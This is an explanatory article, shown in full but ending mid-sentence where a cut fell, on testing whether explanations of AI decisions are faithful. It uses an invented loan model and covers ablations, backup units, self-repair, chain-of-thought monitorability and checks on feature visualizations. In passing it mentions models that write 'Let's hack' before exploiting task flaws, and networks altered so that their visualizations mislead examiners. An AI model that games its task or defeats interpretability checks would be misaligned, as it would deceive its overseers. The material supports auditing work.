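# Checking whether explanations of an AI model match how it decides, and why every channel has to be inspected

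## What an explanation has to match

An explanation of an AI model's decision is an account of why the model produced a particular output from a particular input. People rely on such accounts when they cannot follow the model's arithmetic. A doctor may want to know whether a diagnosis rests on medical evidence, and an applicant may want to know why a bank turned her down.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) lays out the standard US law sets for explanations to credit applicants. A lender that refuses credit must state its "principal reasons", and the official interpretation of the regulation requires that these "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not omit any factor that was a principal reason, though it need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.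 In 2025 the US consumer-finance regulator withdrew its guidance on applying the rule to complex algorithms, but the rule still stands.

It is easy to tell whether a stated reason meets that standard when the model is very small and hard when it is large, so a very small model is a good place to start.

### A loan model with two units

A neural network consists of many small calculating parts called *units*. Each unit takes in numbers, combines them and passes on a result. The number a unit produces for a given input is its *activation*, and the number the network produces at the end is its *output*. The *decision process* is the whole chain of internal causes from input to output.

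Take an invented bank whose model has three inputs: yearly income and debt, both in thousands of dollars, and a postcode. It has two units. The affordability unit subtracts debt from income and passes on the difference, or zero if the difference is negative. The postcode unit produces 10 if the postcode lies in a district on a list of places where many earlier borrowers defaulted, and 0 otherwise. The output is a score:

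score = max(0, income − debt) − postcode activation

The bank lends at a score of 20 or more. An applicant who earns 40, owes 15 and lives in a listed district produces activations of 25 and 10. Her score is 15, so the bank refuses the loan.

Anyone can read this decision process straight from the formula, but that isn't possible with real networks. *Learned Features*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, counts more than 5,000 units in the convolutional layers of Inception V1, an old and fairly small image network. Each unit, usually called a "channel", is a group of neurons that compute the same function at different positions in the image.

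### The kinds of explanation channel

An *explanation channel* is any route by which an account of a model's decision reaches an observer. "Channel" can also mean a unit in the model. Claiming that nothing else influenced a decision requires inspecting every channel in both senses, since another influence could be in any route or unit that nobody inspected.

Some explanation channels describe single units. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) start from random noise and adjust the image step by step until it strongly activates a chosen unit. The alternative is to search the training data for the images that activate the unit most, but if they all show a dog with a tennis ball, the observer cannot tell whether the dog, the ball or the pair matters. The method also works beyond images. As *Learned Features* points out, the same search in a credit model would find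 a combination of applicant details. For the affordability unit, it would find a very high income and no debt. This describes the unit correctly but doesn't show whether the unit mattered for this applicant.

An *attribution* explains a particular case by scoring how much each input contributed to the output. In a text or an image, the scores usually appear as highlighting. Many attribution methods need a reference case for comparison. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that compares a refused applicant with an approved reference profile and divides the difference between their scores among the factors. Suppose the reference applicant earns 50, owes 10 and lives in an unlisted district, for a score of 40. The refused applicant scores 25 points lower, and the procedure assigns 10 of those points to income, 5 to debt and 10 to the postcode.

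The two-unit model writes nothing, but a bank could give the same file to a language model, which could also explain its decision in writing. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, sorts written explanations partly by the order in which the text and the answer appear. A *chain of thought* is the text a language model writes before its final answer. The model generates the answer from both the input and that text, so the text can be part of the decision process, though it isn't guaranteed to be. An explanation written after the answer cannot have helped to produce it. The observer may also be reading a provider's summary of the chain of thought. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, warn that a summary can drop hedging and self-correction and add coherence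 that the original lacked.

The remaining kind of explanation describes the model's internal mechanism, including which activations carry which information and how they contribute to the output. For the loan model, the formula is a complete description. For a large network, researchers build partial descriptions, for instance by training a simple classifier to predict some property from the activations, or by copying activations from one run of the model into another to see what changes.

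### One refusal, four verdicts

The bank writes to the applicant: "We refused your application because your income is too low for your debt." Whether that is a good explanation depends on which property the reader cares about.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines *plausibility* as how convincing an explanation is to people. The letter is very plausible, since any loan officer would expect to read about low income relative to debt.

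*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects the decision process. The letter does reasonably well on this too, because the model does compare income with debt, and an income of 50 would have brought the score to 25 and got the loan approved.

*Completeness* means leaving out nothing that influenced the decision. The letter is incomplete because it omits the postcode, which took 10 points off the applicant's score. With the same income and debt in an unlisted district, she would have scored 25. Everything in the letter is true, but it doesn't tell her that her address was enough to get the application rejected. Some papers use "completeness" as another word for faithfulness, as Shanklin and colleagues note, but cases like this one are a good reason to keep the two terms separate.

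*Monitorability* is the degree to which an observer can detect a given property of the model's behaviour from what they see. An auditor can find out from the letter whether the bank takes income into account, but not whether it uses postcodes, so the letter has no single level of monitorability. With a thousand letters and the application files, she may well detect the use of postcodes, because applicants with equal incomes and debts will have received different answers. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, likewise argue that a language model's monitorability depends on who or what does the monitoring. Li and colleagues, who count monitorability among four properties that each need their own evidence, also require the monitor to do better than a baseline on cases it has not seen.

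An explanation can also be convincing without reflecting how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who reads such an explanation alongside a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They suggest this may be the worst case, because the judge acts on the explanation. An explanation can also have large gaps and still be useful to a monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes chains of thought as incomplete representations of a model's reasoning, yet reports that models which exploit a flaw in their task often write something like "Let's hack" first. Similarly, if a language model's muddled notes on the loan file include the remark that the district is risky, the auditor has found what she was looking for.

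Emmons and colleagues also define *coverage*. A chain of thought has full coverage if it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. Suppose the language model writes: "Income minus debt is 25. A careful lender wants 30. Refuse." Coverage is high because a reader can follow this to the refusal without adding a step. But the model may still have refused because of the postcode, so an explanation with high coverage could be incomplete. Emmons and colleagues explicitly distinguish coverage from faithfulness.

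Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation approximates the decision process and so loses information by definition. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead. The lending rule doesn't require a complete explanation either, since it covers only the principal reasons. But a claim that *nothing else* played a part needs a more complete explanation, and one that is good enough for most purposes can fall well short of supporting it.

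### Why there is no answer key

We can grade an explanation of the loan model by comparing it with the true one, but we usually can't do this for a large model. Someone who holds a large model can print out every activation, but they lack the ability, as Emmons and colleagues put it, to interpret the computation perfectly as a process of reasoning. The several billion multiplications aren't labelled with their role in the decision, such as counting an applicant's postcode against her.

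Human judgement does not show whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Comparing the explanation with reasons that human experts wrote down in advance also fails, because the experts record how the model *should* decide.

Explanations can improve people's decisions even when they don't match the model's reasoning, so comparing decisions made with and without them can't establish a match either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their results would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

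In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) write that when a heatmap emphasises a strange part of a photograph, an observer cannot tell whether the explanation is faulty or the model really used that part. A sensible-looking heatmap is no more trustworthy, since it may be a faulty explanation of a flawed model.

The model's decisions also don't determine how it reaches them. Suppose a rival bank builds a model with one unit, which subtracts the debt and the 10-point postcode penalty from income in a single step and passes on the result, or zero if the result is negative. Like the first model, it uses a lending threshold of 20. The two models agree on every possible application, but only the first has a postcode unit. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, part of the research on faithfulness is based on the assumption that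 models which make the same predictions reason in the same way, but these two make the same predictions in different ways.

So every test of faithfulness measures a proxy and relies on an argument that the proxy tracks the decision process. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives the same reason for a common test of written reasoning, in which researchers add a hint to the question to bias the answer and then check whether the model's explanation mentions the hint.

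### Changing something and running the model again

The hint test is an *intervention*, a deliberate change to an input, an activation or a piece of reasoning, made to see what depends on it. Interventions are the main way to check explanations without an answer key, because they let us test some claims about a model without understanding its insides. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) calls a claim directly model-verifiable when the result of a concrete query to the model determines whether the claim is true. "In an unlisted district she would have got the loan" is such a claim. The examiner can check it without estimating anything, by editing the postcode, running the model and reading the decision.

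Here are several interventions on the refused applicant, who earns 40 and owes 15.

| Change | Affordability unit | Postcode unit | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 10 | 15 | Refuse |
| Income raised to 50 | 35 | 10 | 25 | Lend |
| Postcode moved to an unlisted district | 25 | 0 | 25 | Lend |
| Postcode left alone, postcode unit set to 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 | Lend |
| Debt cut to 10 and postcode moved | 30 | 0 | 30 | Lend |

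Raising her income confirms the reason the bank gave, but an examiner who made only that change would miss the influence of her postcode, which the bank left out. Changing the postcode reveals it. Setting the postcode unit to 0 is an *ablation*, an intervention that removes a part or replaces its activation with an uninformative value. The ablation locates the influence inside the network. Editing the input cannot do this, because the same edit to the postcode would also flip the rival bank's decision, even though that bank's model has no postcode unit.

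Interventions also have limits. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* recommends marking a result inconclusive if the edit is invalid, describes an impossible situation or changes several meaningful factors at once. A negative debt would be impossible. If the bank's model also used the value of the applicant's home, changing her postcode but not that value might describe a house that doesn't exist.

A valid result also applies only to the case tested. Another applicant in the listed district earns 75 and owes 15, for a score of 50. Moving him to an unlisted district raises the score to 60, and the bank lends either way. An examiner who records only the decision will conclude that the postcode did not affect his case, although it lowered his score by the same 10 points. This is a *false all-clear*, a check that passes although the explanation does not match the decision process.

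Even with valid edits and exact scores, two reasonable tests of an explanation can give opposite results. For example, the explanation for the refused applicant might be the single word "income". If we replace her income with the 50 from the same approved reference profile, the bank lends. The refusal therefore depended on her income, and the explanation passes this test. If we instead keep her income and replace everything else, as in the last row of the table, the bank also lends. The explanation fails this second test because her income was not enough to produce the refusal.

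Shanklin and colleagues prove that three established tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that this happens because such explanations are ambiguous, which seems right at least for attributions and for selected sets of inputs. The explanation "income" can mean that the decision depended on income or that income was sufficient for it, and an examiner has to choose between those claims before a test result means anything.

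## Why a complete match requires checking every channel

How much of the model an examiner has to inspect also depends on the claim. "The model used her income" is an *existence claim*. It is true if income affected the score by at least one path, so a single intervention proves it if changing income changes the score. Raising the refused applicant's income to 50 proved it without inspecting any of the model's units.

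"The model did not use her postcode" is a *coverage claim*. It is true only if the postcode did not affect the output through any path, so an examiner who tests one path and finds nothing has ruled out only that path. Coverage claims are easy to overlook because a single word can introduce one. In its letter, the bank makes an existence claim about income and debt. If it had written "*only* because", it would also have made a claim about every other input, every unit, and any notes a language model wrote on the file.

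### The stated reasons and everything else

A coverage claim is easier to test when the examiner writes it as a sum. The refused applicant scores 15 and the approved reference applicant 40, and the difference splits like this:

total effect = effect through the stated reasons + effect through everything else

25 = 15 + 10

Replacing only the refused applicant's income and debt with the reference values raises her score by 15. Keeping her income and debt and replacing everything else raises it by 10. An explanation that names only income and debt is complete only if the second replacement doesn't change her score. It does, so the examiner knows that the letter leaves something out even before suspecting the postcode.

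The plain sum works because this model adds up its contributions. Suppose that a listed postcode instead cuts the score by 40%. The refused applicant still scores 15, which is 60% of 25, and changing everything still raises her score by 25, to 40. Changing only her income and debt raises it by 9, to 24, and changing only her postcode raises it by 10, to 25. Those gains add up to 19. The missing 6 points are an *interaction*, an effect that appears only when both things change. For a completeness claim, the 6 points belong with everything else, because they would vanish if the postcode had no influence.

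Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive the same three-part split for language models: an effect through the part under study, an effect around it, and an interaction. They also show that the usual experiment includes or omits the interaction depending on where the experimenter starts. In the loan example, an examiner who starts from the refused file and inserts the reference income and debt measures an effect of 9 points. Starting from the reference file and inserting the refused applicant's income and debt lowers the score from 40 to 25, an effect of 15 points, which is the same 9 plus an interaction of 6. An examiner could report either number as "the effect of income and debt".

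The interaction disappears if everything downstream of the part only adds up what it receives, and it stays small if the two compared inputs differ little. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this on *attention heads*, the parts of a language model that move information from earlier words to later ones. They ranked the heads by importance in both ways. On a grammar task whose paired sentences differed in a single word, the two rankings agreed almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.996. On a task about names, whose paired sentences differed more, the correlation fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium, a model OpenAI released in 2019. Effects that add up for two nearly identical inputs may therefore not add up for inputs that differ more.

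### Two units that cover for each other

Suppose the bank's model has two postcode units, each producing 10 for a listed district, and subtracts the larger activation from the applicant's score. The refused applicant's score is 25 − 10 = 15. If the examiner sets either postcode unit to 0, the other still produces 10 and the score is still 15. Setting both to 0 raises the score to 25, and the bank lends.

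So an examiner can remove every unit in the model one at a time, see no effect from either postcode unit, and wrongly conclude that the postcode played no part. Subtler tests can also miss a backup. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant part in the intact model. The two can have the same activation, the same effect on the output when nudged slightly, and the same effect when removed. They differ only once some other part is gone.

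The examiner therefore has to test combinations. A layer with 512 units contains 130,816 pairs, and testing them all at a thousand runs a second takes a little over two minutes. Testing the 22 million groups of three takes about six hours, the groups of four a month, and the groups of five nine years, all for one applicant. There are 2 to the power of 512 possible groups of any size, a number with 155 digits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that only an exhaustive search is guaranteed to account for every interaction, and that nobody can carry one out on a current model.

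Gong and colleagues propose a test that takes fewer runs. The examiner removes a part already known to matter, then removes each remaining part in turn and checks whether removing it has a larger effect than it did in the intact model. With one postcode unit already gone, removing the other changes the score by 10 instead of 0. The test takes about a thousand runs for a layer of 512 units, but the examiner has to know which part to remove first. Without that knowledge, the examiner would have to repeat the test starting from each unit, which again means testing every pair.

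Explanation channels can also substitute for each other. Suppose a language model reads the loan file, writes in its notes that the district is risky, and refuses the loan. The examiner deletes the remark and lets the model finish again, but it still refuses because the postcode is in the file. Then the examiner restores the remark and hides the postcode, and the model refuses because of the remark. Judging by either test alone, the blocked route seems not to matter.

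### Two influences that cancel

Another model might have two units that use postcode. One subtracts 10 from the score of applicants in listed districts, and the other adds 10 for those who earn at least 40. An applicant in a listed district earns 40 and owes 25, so her score is 40 − 25 − 10 + 10 = 15, and the bank refuses her. Moving her to an unlisted district leaves the score at 15. An explanation that mentions only income and debt therefore passes, because the effect through everything else is zero.

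But the model does use postcodes. A neighbour who earns 39 and owes 15 gets the penalty without the bonus, scores 14 and is turned down, although the same file from an unlisted district would score 24. The first applicant's sum contained a zero only because the penalty and the bonus were the same size and cancelled out. A complete match therefore requires every influence inside the "everything else" term to be zero, and a zero total doesn't establish that.

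The redundant pair and the cancelling pair respond to the same tests in opposite ways:

| Intervention | Redundant pair | Cancelling pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15, refuse | 15, refuse |
| Remove one unit | 15, refuse | 25, lend (penalty removed) |
| Remove the other unit | 15, refuse | 5, refuse (bonus removed) |
| Remove both units | 25, lend | 15, refuse |
| Move the applicant to an unlisted district | 25, lend | 15, refuse |

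Removing one unit at a time reveals the cancelling pair but misses the redundant pair. Removing both units in a pair together, or editing the postcode, does the opposite. An examiner who uses only one of these tests will wrongly clear one of the models.

Doing both is much better, but it still isn't a guarantee. If the model has two copies of the penalty unit and two of the bonus unit, and uses the larger activation of each kind, then removing any one unit changes nothing, and neither does removing all four. The examiner sees an effect only after removing both copies of one kind and leaving at least one copy of the other. With three copies of each, testing every pair would also miss the effect.

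Whether a cancelled influence counts as an influence depends on the claim being made. For the applicant who earns 40, it is true that her postcode made no difference to the outcome, and for her purposes that may be all that matters. But the model did use her postcode, and a regulator who believed otherwise would be surprised when the model refused her neighbour.

### What a sample can rule out

An examiner faced with numbers like these may decide to inspect a sample. Suppose a layer has 512 units, each with a picture of what it responds to, and the examiner checks 50 at random. Suppose also, generously, that every check is correct.

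If exactly one picture is misleading, the examiner misses it with a probability of 462/512, or about 90%. If 26 pictures are misleading, about one in twenty, the probability of missing them all is

(462/512) × (461/511) × … × (437/487) ≈ 0.06

Fifty clean results are therefore decent evidence that few of the 512 pictures are misleading. If 29 or more were, a clean sample would have had less than a 5% chance of turning up. But fifty clean results are almost no evidence that *none* is misleading. For a 95% chance of catching a single misleading picture, the examiner would have to check 487, and checking the other 25 would add little work. Even one can matter, since one postcode unit in the loan model was enough to get an applicant refused.

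These figures also depend on the sample being random. If the model's provider picks the 50 units, or the examiner picks the ones with the clearest pictures, the calculation doesn't apply to the rest. And if a change to the model moved a suspicious unit's behaviour elsewhere, a sample that includes that unit may still miss where the behaviour went. For this reason, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, also compared units with all the others in their layer.

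### Compensation in real networks

Researchers have found both kinds of arrangement in language models. The best-studied case is a task in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom left the office, Tom handed the keys to", the model should continue with "Anna". The *margin* measures the model's preference as the score it gives the right name minus the score it gives the wrong one.

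Three attention heads do much of the copying of the right name to the output. When Gong and colleagues removed all three, the average margin fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight other heads had roughly tripled their combined contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that these eight were compensating for the removal, Gong and colleagues froze them at their normal outputs, and the margin dropped by a further 0.57. Removing the three main heads together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

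Because the backups in this task were already known, Gong and colleagues could also use it to check their test that needs less computation. The test ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they started from three wrong heads that caused similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, which is worse than guessing. The test is therefore good at finding the backups of a part the examiner has correctly identified, but if the examiner starts from the wrong part, finding no backups is very weak evidence that there are none.

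*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found the same effect in a model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements. When the researchers replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt, a later attention layer increased its contribution. Late layers that normally lower the score of the leading word also lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model had been trained without *dropout*, a method that switches off random units so that a network learns to manage without them. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout caused the effect.

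Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then removed single heads from several model families while the models read ordinary training text. Self-repair was widespread but partial and erratic. For the same head, the amount of repair varied greatly from one word to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Perhaps 30% of the repair was a side effect of the removal and needed no backup. Before producing its scores, a language model divides the sum of all contributions by a measure of their overall size. Removing a large contribution shrinks that measure, which boosts the remaining contributions.

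Rushing and Nanda also describe a cancellation that looks like repair. An early part adds x to a word's score, and a later part that depends on it subtracts 0.7x. Removing the early part also removes the later part's subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x. An examiner who measures only the final score will think that the early part contributed little or that another part compensated for its removal.

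Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is what self-repair mostly is. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, found the one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict, and turned that signal down in steps instead of deleting it. They then measured how much other parts contributed to the verdict at each step. A dormant backup should stay at its resting level for a while and then switch on. A part that had been opposing the signal all along, which they call a *counterweight*, should respond in proportion. Their model of that response is a straight line:

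contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the main signal, "own" is what the part contributes independently of it, and the slope γ is negative for a counterweight. Of 81 parts that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the parts' contributions at strengths in between fairly well.

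That is good evidence against sudden switching in the parts they tested. It is weaker for networks in general, because most of it comes from one true-or-false task and because Ahmad and colleagues chose parts whose output favoured or suppressed words about truth. They did find seven heads that follow the line in GPT-2 small's name task, but all seven are counterweights.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, try to measure the mechanisms separately. They take the contribution they removed and subtract the release of heads that had been suppressing the right name, the net response of all other parts, and the rescaling at the end. The remainder is the damage that reaches the output. When they removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, these three effects together repaired 0.97 points of margin, with 0.32 from released suppression, 0.51 from the other parts, and the small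 remainder from rescaling. The 0.51 is a net figure, so it could include counterweights as well as true backups. The dispute remains open, and an examiner has to be ready for either, because removing a single component changes the output if it is an active counterweight but not if it is a dormant backup.

The amount of compensation also depends on the model's size. For an equal loss of 0.5 points, Gupta and colleagues found that a model with 410 million parameters restored slightly more than the full loss, while one with 12 billion restored only about a quarter. Single removals therefore give a more accurate picture of the larger model on this task. This is mildly encouraging, but 12 billion parameters is small by current standards, and some backups still compensated at every size. Because compensation varies with size, an examiner can't calibrate a test on a small model and assume that it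 works the same way on a big one.

In the name task, compensation prevents the separate effects of the stated reasons and everything else from adding up to their combined effect. Earlier researchers had explained GPT-2 small's behaviour with 26 of its 144 heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing those 26 lowered the margin by 4.75, and removing the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. These effects sum to 6.19, but removing all 144 heads lowered the margin by only 3.68, less than removing the 26 alone. The gap is an interaction of about −2.5. The other 118 heads raise the margin when the 26 are present and push towards the wrong name when the 26 are absent, so no single number describes their influence.

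### When full coverage is more than anyone needs

It is fair to object that nobody can meet this standard and that most people don't need it. Rushing and Nanda make a version of this point about their own findings, arguing that researchers who map a mechanism only have to sort its parts into important and unimportant. A few parts matter far more than the rest, and because repair is usually partial, they still stand out after it has masked some of their effect. This seems right for mapping a mechanism, but a claim that nothing else played a part is false if even one unit was overlooked. Rushing and Nanda also warn that repair can be complete on narrow sets of inputs.

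It is often sensible to claim less. The lending rule requires only the principal reasons, and a bank could support "no other factor moved her score by more than 2 points" without showing that every other influence was zero. The examiner should then apply the limit to the combined effect of the other factors, because 20 units that each move the score by half a point in the same direction move it by 10 points together.

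Another way is to limit the claim to a stated set of inputs. Suppose the bank decided 3,000 applications last year and lends in 200 districts. The examiner can run every application with every district, and at a thousand runs a second, all 600,000 runs take ten minutes. If no decision changes, then no applicant in that set would have had a different answer in another district. This is a complete check of a useful claim, and redundant or cancelling units can't invalidate it, because the claim is about decisions and not how the model reached them. The check doesn't cover new applications or rule out that the value of an applicant's home gave away her location. Ahmad and colleagues similarly limit their claim about the straight line to the range of signal strengths that occur naturally, since the response levels off beyond it.

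A third possibility is to build the model so that there is less to inspect. The bank could split its model into two parts, one that reads the file and outputs two numbers, income and debt, and another that decides from those numbers alone. The postcode could then affect the decision only through the two numbers, however many units the second part has and however they compensate for each other. Restricting what each part reads can also simplify how the parts interact. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 129 small networks that a compiler had built from written programs, with each operation reading only the variables it needs, and in 99 of them the interactions were practically zero. A checking method that works well on such networks has therefore passed an easier test than ordinary models would provide.

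The examiner still has to check what passes through the narrow point. If the reading half reports an income of 40.01 for listed districts and 40.00 for the others, the decimals carry information about the postcode. Rounding to whole thousands prevents this, but the reading half could also subtract a thousand from every income in a listed district, and the examiner could detect that only by comparing the reported incomes with the payslips.

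Ordinary language models have no such narrow point. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain that each layer has a bypass that carries information around whatever part the examiner is studying. The chain of thought isn't a narrow point either, because the model can still read the file while it writes its answer. A bank could make it one by giving a fresh copy of the model only the chain of thought and letting that copy decide. The examiner would then have a single text to check, though a page of prose leaves far more room for a hint about the district than two decimals do.

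## Testing pictures of what internal units respond to

An examiner who has to inspect every unit of an image network needs to know what each one responds to. Examiners usually rely on a *feature visualization*, an image that a computer synthesizes to activate one unit as strongly as possible. If a unit's picture looks like dog fur, the examiner hopes to conclude that the unit also responds to dog fur in real photographs. The checks in this section test that inference.

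### Making the picture

The procedure keeps the network fixed and changes the image:

1. Choose a unit and fill an image with random noise.
2. Run the image through the network and record the unit's activation.
3. Calculate for every pixel how much a tiny change in its value would raise the activation. Together these numbers are the *gradient*.
4. Change each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation.
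5. Go back to step 2, and repeat a few hundred times.

If x is the image, f(x) the unit's activation and η the size of a step, each round replaces x with

x + η · ∂f/∂x

This is like climbing a hill in fog by always stepping uphill. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out that the climb may end at a peak that isn't the highest.

Without constraints, the procedure produces fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but means nothing to a person. Researchers therefore add constraints, and *Feature Visualization* describes the trade-offs of each. Blurring the image at every step removes the noise but also weakens real edges. Randomly shifting, rotating and rescaling the image between steps favours patterns that still activate the unit after such changes. Using a second network that has learned what photographs look like gives the most realistic results,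 but makes it unclear which parts of the picture came from the unit and which from that network.

A single picture may also show only part of what a unit responds to. One unit's picture had eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues then generated several pictures for the unit, using a method that rewarded differences between them. Some had no eyes, which suggested that the unit mostly responded to fur texture. Photographs supported this, including one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars.

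Synthetic pictures help people predict what activates a unit. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), participants saw either synthetic pictures or natural photographs that strongly activate a unit, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. They did well above chance with synthetic pictures, but better with photographs. The main argument for synthetic pictures is that they separate what causes a unit to respond from what merely appears alongside the cause. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) tested this by asking participants which of two manipulated images activates a unit more. Synthetic pictures helped more than no reference images, but not substantially more than alternatives such as natural photographs.

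### Comparing pictures with photographs, layer by layer

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) altered networks so that their feature visualizations were unrelated to how the units respond to photographs, with almost no change in accuracy. An examiner who suspects such an alteration and has an earlier version of the model can compare the two. Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether the visualizations are reliable in unaltered networks.

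Their check assumes that if a picture of a cat explains how a network processes photographs of cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as those photographs do. They applied the check to units in the last layer because training assigns each of those units to a known class, so it is clear what each one should respond to.

1. Run photographs of one class, such as cats, through the network and record every layer's activations. Do the same for photographs of other classes and for feature visualizations of the cat unit.
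2. In each layer, compare pairs of images by *Spearman rank correlation*. This ranks the layer's activations from weakest to strongest for each image and measures how well the two rankings agree. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated rankings score about 0.
3. Average the scores separately for cat photographs paired with each other, with photographs of other classes, and with cat visualizations.
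4. Rescale the result so that the same-class average becomes 1 and the different-class average becomes 0.

Suppose that in some layer two cat photographs have an average correlation of 0.50, a cat photograph and a photograph of something else 0.20, and a cat photograph and a cat visualization 0.23. The rescaled similarity is

(0.23 − 0.20) / (0.50 − 0.20) = 0.1

In that layer, the visualization resembles cat photographs hardly more than a photograph of a pizza does.

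Geirhos and colleagues ran the check on Inception-V1. The visualizations' similarity scores stayed near the different-class baseline through about the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result. The late rise is weak evidence in the visualizations' favour, because the procedure creates them by maximizing a unit in the last layer, and an image can produce similar late activations through different processing in earlier layers.

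The test covered ten random classes with ten visualizations each, and only a sample of the possible comparisons, because comparing all the photographs in the test collection would have taken about 1,800 years. It also covered only one network, and Geirhos and colleagues say the results might differ for other networks.

After a reviewer objected that the visualizations might fail only because they don't look like photographs, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the baselines with two other collections of photographs. One contained new photographs of the same classes, on which ordinary models are 10 to 15 percentage points less accurate, and the other contained only objects from classes the network had never learned. Even in these collections, photographs of the same class resembled each other much more than the visualizations resembled ordinary photographs, except in the last few layers. An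 ordinary change in the type of photograph therefore doesn't explain the failure, but the visualizations may differ from ordinary photographs much more than either collection did. Even if that is why they fail, they still don't help an examiner who wants to know how the network handles photographs.

The same-class baseline is also hard to match. Two photographs of airplanes often share a blue sky, but a picture showing only what is needed to activate the airplane unit would leave the sky out. A score somewhat below 1 is therefore no reason to reject a picture. A score near 0 is a more serious problem in the middle layers, where units respond to parts of objects, because a good picture of an airplane should at least activate the units that respond to wings.

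In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) also found problems with the standard pictures when they fed visualizations of whole classes back into the networks that had produced them. ResNet50, another image network, assigned only 21% of the standard pictures to the right class, even though the procedure had maximized that class's score. Their own method instead adjusts an image until its activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those of real photographs. ResNet50 classified 99.9% of these pictures correctly, and a separate model that wasn't used to make them recognized 67%, compared with 7% of the standard ones. In a study with 58 participants, people also found the new pictures easier to understand.

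These pictures are clearly better, but the layer-by-layer check would be a weaker test of them because the method already optimizes something close to what the check measures. For units inside the network, the method also relies on the image patches that activate the unit most and on an attribution method used to identify which activations matter. An error in either could affect the picture.

### What a passing picture can still hide

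A failed check is evidence against a picture, but a pass doesn't show that the picture is right. Geirhos and colleagues imagine training data in which every cow stands on grass. A unit responds only to the grass, but its visualization is a realistic cow in a meadow. The picture would pass the check because it activates the same units as photographs of cows, and the examiner would wrongly conclude that the unit responds to cows.

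Photographs that strongly activate a unit always pass the check, because the network processes them like other natural images. They can still mislead, as with the dog and the tennis ball. According to *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), researchers commonly look at the nine photographs that activate a unit most, but these may show only one of several things the unit responds to, and the collection they come from may lack photographs that would reveal the others. Nanfack and colleagues showed that someone with access to a model can also change which photographs activate a unit most.

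The choice of cutoff can also change what a unit appears to respond to. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) show that when strong activations are rare, the images above a cutoff tend to cluster just above it, so a small change to the cutoff can replace many of the examples. They propose weighting images gradually by activation, so that no image suddenly drops out. In a simple two-dimensional simulation with a high target activation, a small change in the target altered the weighted selection only about half as much as the cutoff selection. For real image models, they generate the examples with a network trained on photographs, which again makes it uncertain how much of a picture comes from the unit.

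A simpler precaution is to look beyond the strongest activations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) divides the range between zero and a unit's highest activation into ten equal intervals and draws random photographs from each. If a unit responds strongly to dogs and moderately to carpets, carpets will then appear among the examples.

### What the peak says about everything else

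Even a perfect feature visualization would show only the input at which a unit's activation is highest, and a second picture could show the input at which it is lowest. Geirhos and colleagues asked how well someone who knows only these two inputs, and the activation at each, can predict the unit's response to any other input.

There is always one safe answer, which is to predict the midpoint between the lowest and highest activation every time. The error is then never more than half the range:

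largest error ≤ (highest activation − lowest activation) / 2

They prove that no method of prediction from the same information can guarantee an error of less than half the range. This holds for arbitrary functions, neural networks, *monotonic* functions (which only rise or only fall), and *piecewise affine* functions (which consist of straight segments). For any prediction method and any unit, there is a unit of the same type, with the same peak and low point, for which the method is wrong by at least that much.

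Two invented units from a credit model show why. Both read only the applicant's income in thousands, which lies between 0 and 100:

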